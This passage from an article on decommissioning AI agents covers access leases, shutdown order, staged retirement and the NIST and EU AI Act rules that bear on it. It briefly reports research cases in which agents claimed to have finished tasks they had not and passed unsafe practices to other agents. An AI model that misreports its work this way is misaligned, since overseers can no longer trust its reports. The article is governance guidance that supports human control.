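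It is often better to end an agent's access on a condition than on a fixed date. If a regulator extends a recall to September, an agent with a fixed end date will stop too soon. With a weekly lease, the recall manager can keep renewing the agent's access until the recall ends. If it ends on a random day of the week, the agent stays active for three and a half days afterwards on average.

Shorter leases take more work. If a company has 500 agents and each renewal takes five minutes, weekly leases use about 2,170 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. Monthly leases use 500 hours, but leave an agent running for about 15 days on average after its purpose ends. The shop could reasonably give its refund agent a weekly lease and an agent that only drafts product descriptions a quarterly one. The owner also needs a warning a few days before the lease lapses, so that refunds don't stop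 while customers are still claiming them because the owner is on holiday.

### Why short-lived keys are not enough

Companies often object that their agents need permanent access. *Shadow Agents, Standing Privileges, and the Governance Gap Between Deployment and Discovery* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026), an O'Reilly Media article, cites a survey by the security vendor Delinea. In the survey, 74% of organisations said that programs and AI agents needed permanent access to keep services running, and 59% said they had no workable alternative. The survey also found that 34% used long-lived credentials, while 16% used *just-in-time authorisation*, which grants access only when a task needs it.

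Just-in-time access limits what a thief can do, because a stolen key soon stops working. It does much less to stop an agent that has outlived its purpose. If a computer issues the refund agent a new 15-minute key whenever an email arrives, the agent can go on paying refunds for years. A lease on the agent's purpose has to involve a person who knows whether the recall is still open. Using both short-lived keys and a lease answers the uptime objection fairly well, since software can replace the keys every few minutes while the recall manager answers one question a week.

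### The order in which to switch things off

At the end of the recall, the shop should remove the triggers before it cancels the credentials. If it cancels the payment key first, the agent may be unable to send a refund it has already promised a customer. Removing the triggers first lets the agent finish the refunds it has started. In an emergency, such as a fraud in progress, the shop should cancel the credentials first, because stopping the payments matters more than avoiding confusion for a few customers.

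Cancelling an agent's key is easy only if nothing else uses it. If the refund agent shares a payment key with the shop's checkout, the shop can't cancel it without halting sales, and will be tempted to leave it active. NHIMG, an industry site on the accounts that programs use, lists shared credentials, inherited permissions and leftover automation as the reasons why "mostly retired" systems still operate.

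The agent's records need to be separated from its working notes. The shop's accountants will need the record of who received $40, and an investigator may later need to see why the agent paid a particular claim. A working note such as "accept a photo instead of a receipt" was reasonable for a dangerous kettle, but another agent that can read it might apply it to every return. Shapira and colleagues saw agents pass unsafe practices to one another.

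NIST's playbook also suggests keeping whatever the company would need to understand the retired system or run it again, and its examples include usernames and passwords. A store of working passwords for abandoned agents would be an obvious target for thieves. The shop can keep the list of accounts for its records if it cancels the passwords first.

Sub-agents need their own entries in the inventory. Suppose the refund agent sends customers' photos to a second agent, which checks that they show the right kettle. Arrakis found agents that hand tasks to others in this way, each using its own credentials. With that setup, cancelling the refund agent's keys would leave the photo checker with full access to customers' files.

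The final test has to check the systems the agent could reach, because the agent's own report isn't reliable. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents said they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't. The shop should send a fake claim to the recall address, call the old webhook, try each cancelled key and look for programs that the agent left running. It should then watch the payment records for longer than the longest gap between the agent's scheduled runs, because a test on the tenth would miss a job that runs on the first of each month.

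### When other systems depend on the agent

Switching off an agent can do harm too. Suppose the shop's finance software reads the refund agent's log at the end of each month to work out sales tax. If the recall team doesn't know this and deletes the agent and its log on 1 July, the July accounts will be wrong. NIST warns that "irregular or indiscriminate termination" can increase an organisation's risk, and asks organisations to consider business continuity, the systems that feed into the agent or use its results, and the move to any replacement.

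People also misjudge when to stop agents. Before Shapira and colleagues began their loop tests, an owner saw two agents replying to each other in what looked like an endless loop, panicked and took down Flux. In fact, a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

A *staged retirement* makes the reversible changes first. The shop would announce the date, then turn off the triggers but keep the log readable. A week later it would suspend the credentials without deleting them. If finance complained, the shop could restore what they needed within minutes. It would delete the agent only after enough time had passed without complaints. The agent can't pay anyone while its credentials are suspended, so waiting carries little risk.

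How long to pause an agent depends on how often others use it. If they use it regularly, the pause has to cover a full cycle, which means more than three months for a system that reads the log each quarter. For irregular use, suppose an unknown system needs the agent once every 30 days on average, at random times. The chance of hearing nothing during a pause of t days is then e^(−t/30). For a 30-day pause that is 37%, so a month without hearing from anyone is weak evidence that nobody needs the agent. For a 90-day pause it is 5%.

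Staged retirement also requires controls that can switch off one part of a system at a time. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. The same order would have disrupted far more businesses if it had covered a model that thousands of companies had used for a year.

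### What the rules require

American rules on retiring AI are mostly voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists results that an organisation should achieve. Four of them bear directly on forgotten agents:

| Item | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | A way to keep an inventory of AI systems |
| Govern 1.7 | Procedures for phasing out systems safely |
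| Manage 2.4 | Means and assigned responsibility for deactivating systems that do not perform as intended |
| Manage 4.1 | A monitoring plan for deployed systems that includes decommissioning |

Manage 2.4 covers a faulty agent better than one that works perfectly for a recall that has ended. The playbook's text on this item, reproduced by myctrl.tools, does include the end of a system's lifetime among the reasons to deactivate it. Map 1.4 comes closer to addressing the problem by calling for organisations to re-evaluate the business value or context of an existing system. NIST's *Manage*, the playbook's chapter on responding to risks, recommends regular monitoring for drift, but a drift monitor would not flag the refund agent.

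NIST is revising the framework, so these items may change. Federal agencies have a firmer duty to inventory their AI uses under two White House memos, M-25-21 and M-25-22. But according to GovLoop's *The Missing Conversation*, the memos leave procedures for retiring a system implicit.

Guidance written for agents is still at an early stage. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). It also invited comments until 2 April on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) that proposes a laboratory demonstration of how to identify agents and control their access with commercial products. Attribit ID, a commentary site on agents' identities, points out that none of the draft's five focus areas is revocation, the removal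 of access. If the demonstration follows that plan, it will help companies give agents access properly but may do little to help them remove it.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties here cover only *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider of such a system must monitor how it performs throughout its life. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it out of use by existing ones. An organisation using a high-risk system must also monitor it. If the system may pose a serious enough risk, the organisation must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. People overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

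Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check which date now applies to its system.

The kettle shop would probably face none of these duties, because paying refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even for a hiring agent, the duty to withdraw or suspend begins with a breach or a risk, and the end of the project doesn't count as either. Other countries' rules do little to fill this gap. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws and guidelines from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully specified who coordinates the stop, what records to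 keep, or when the system may restart.
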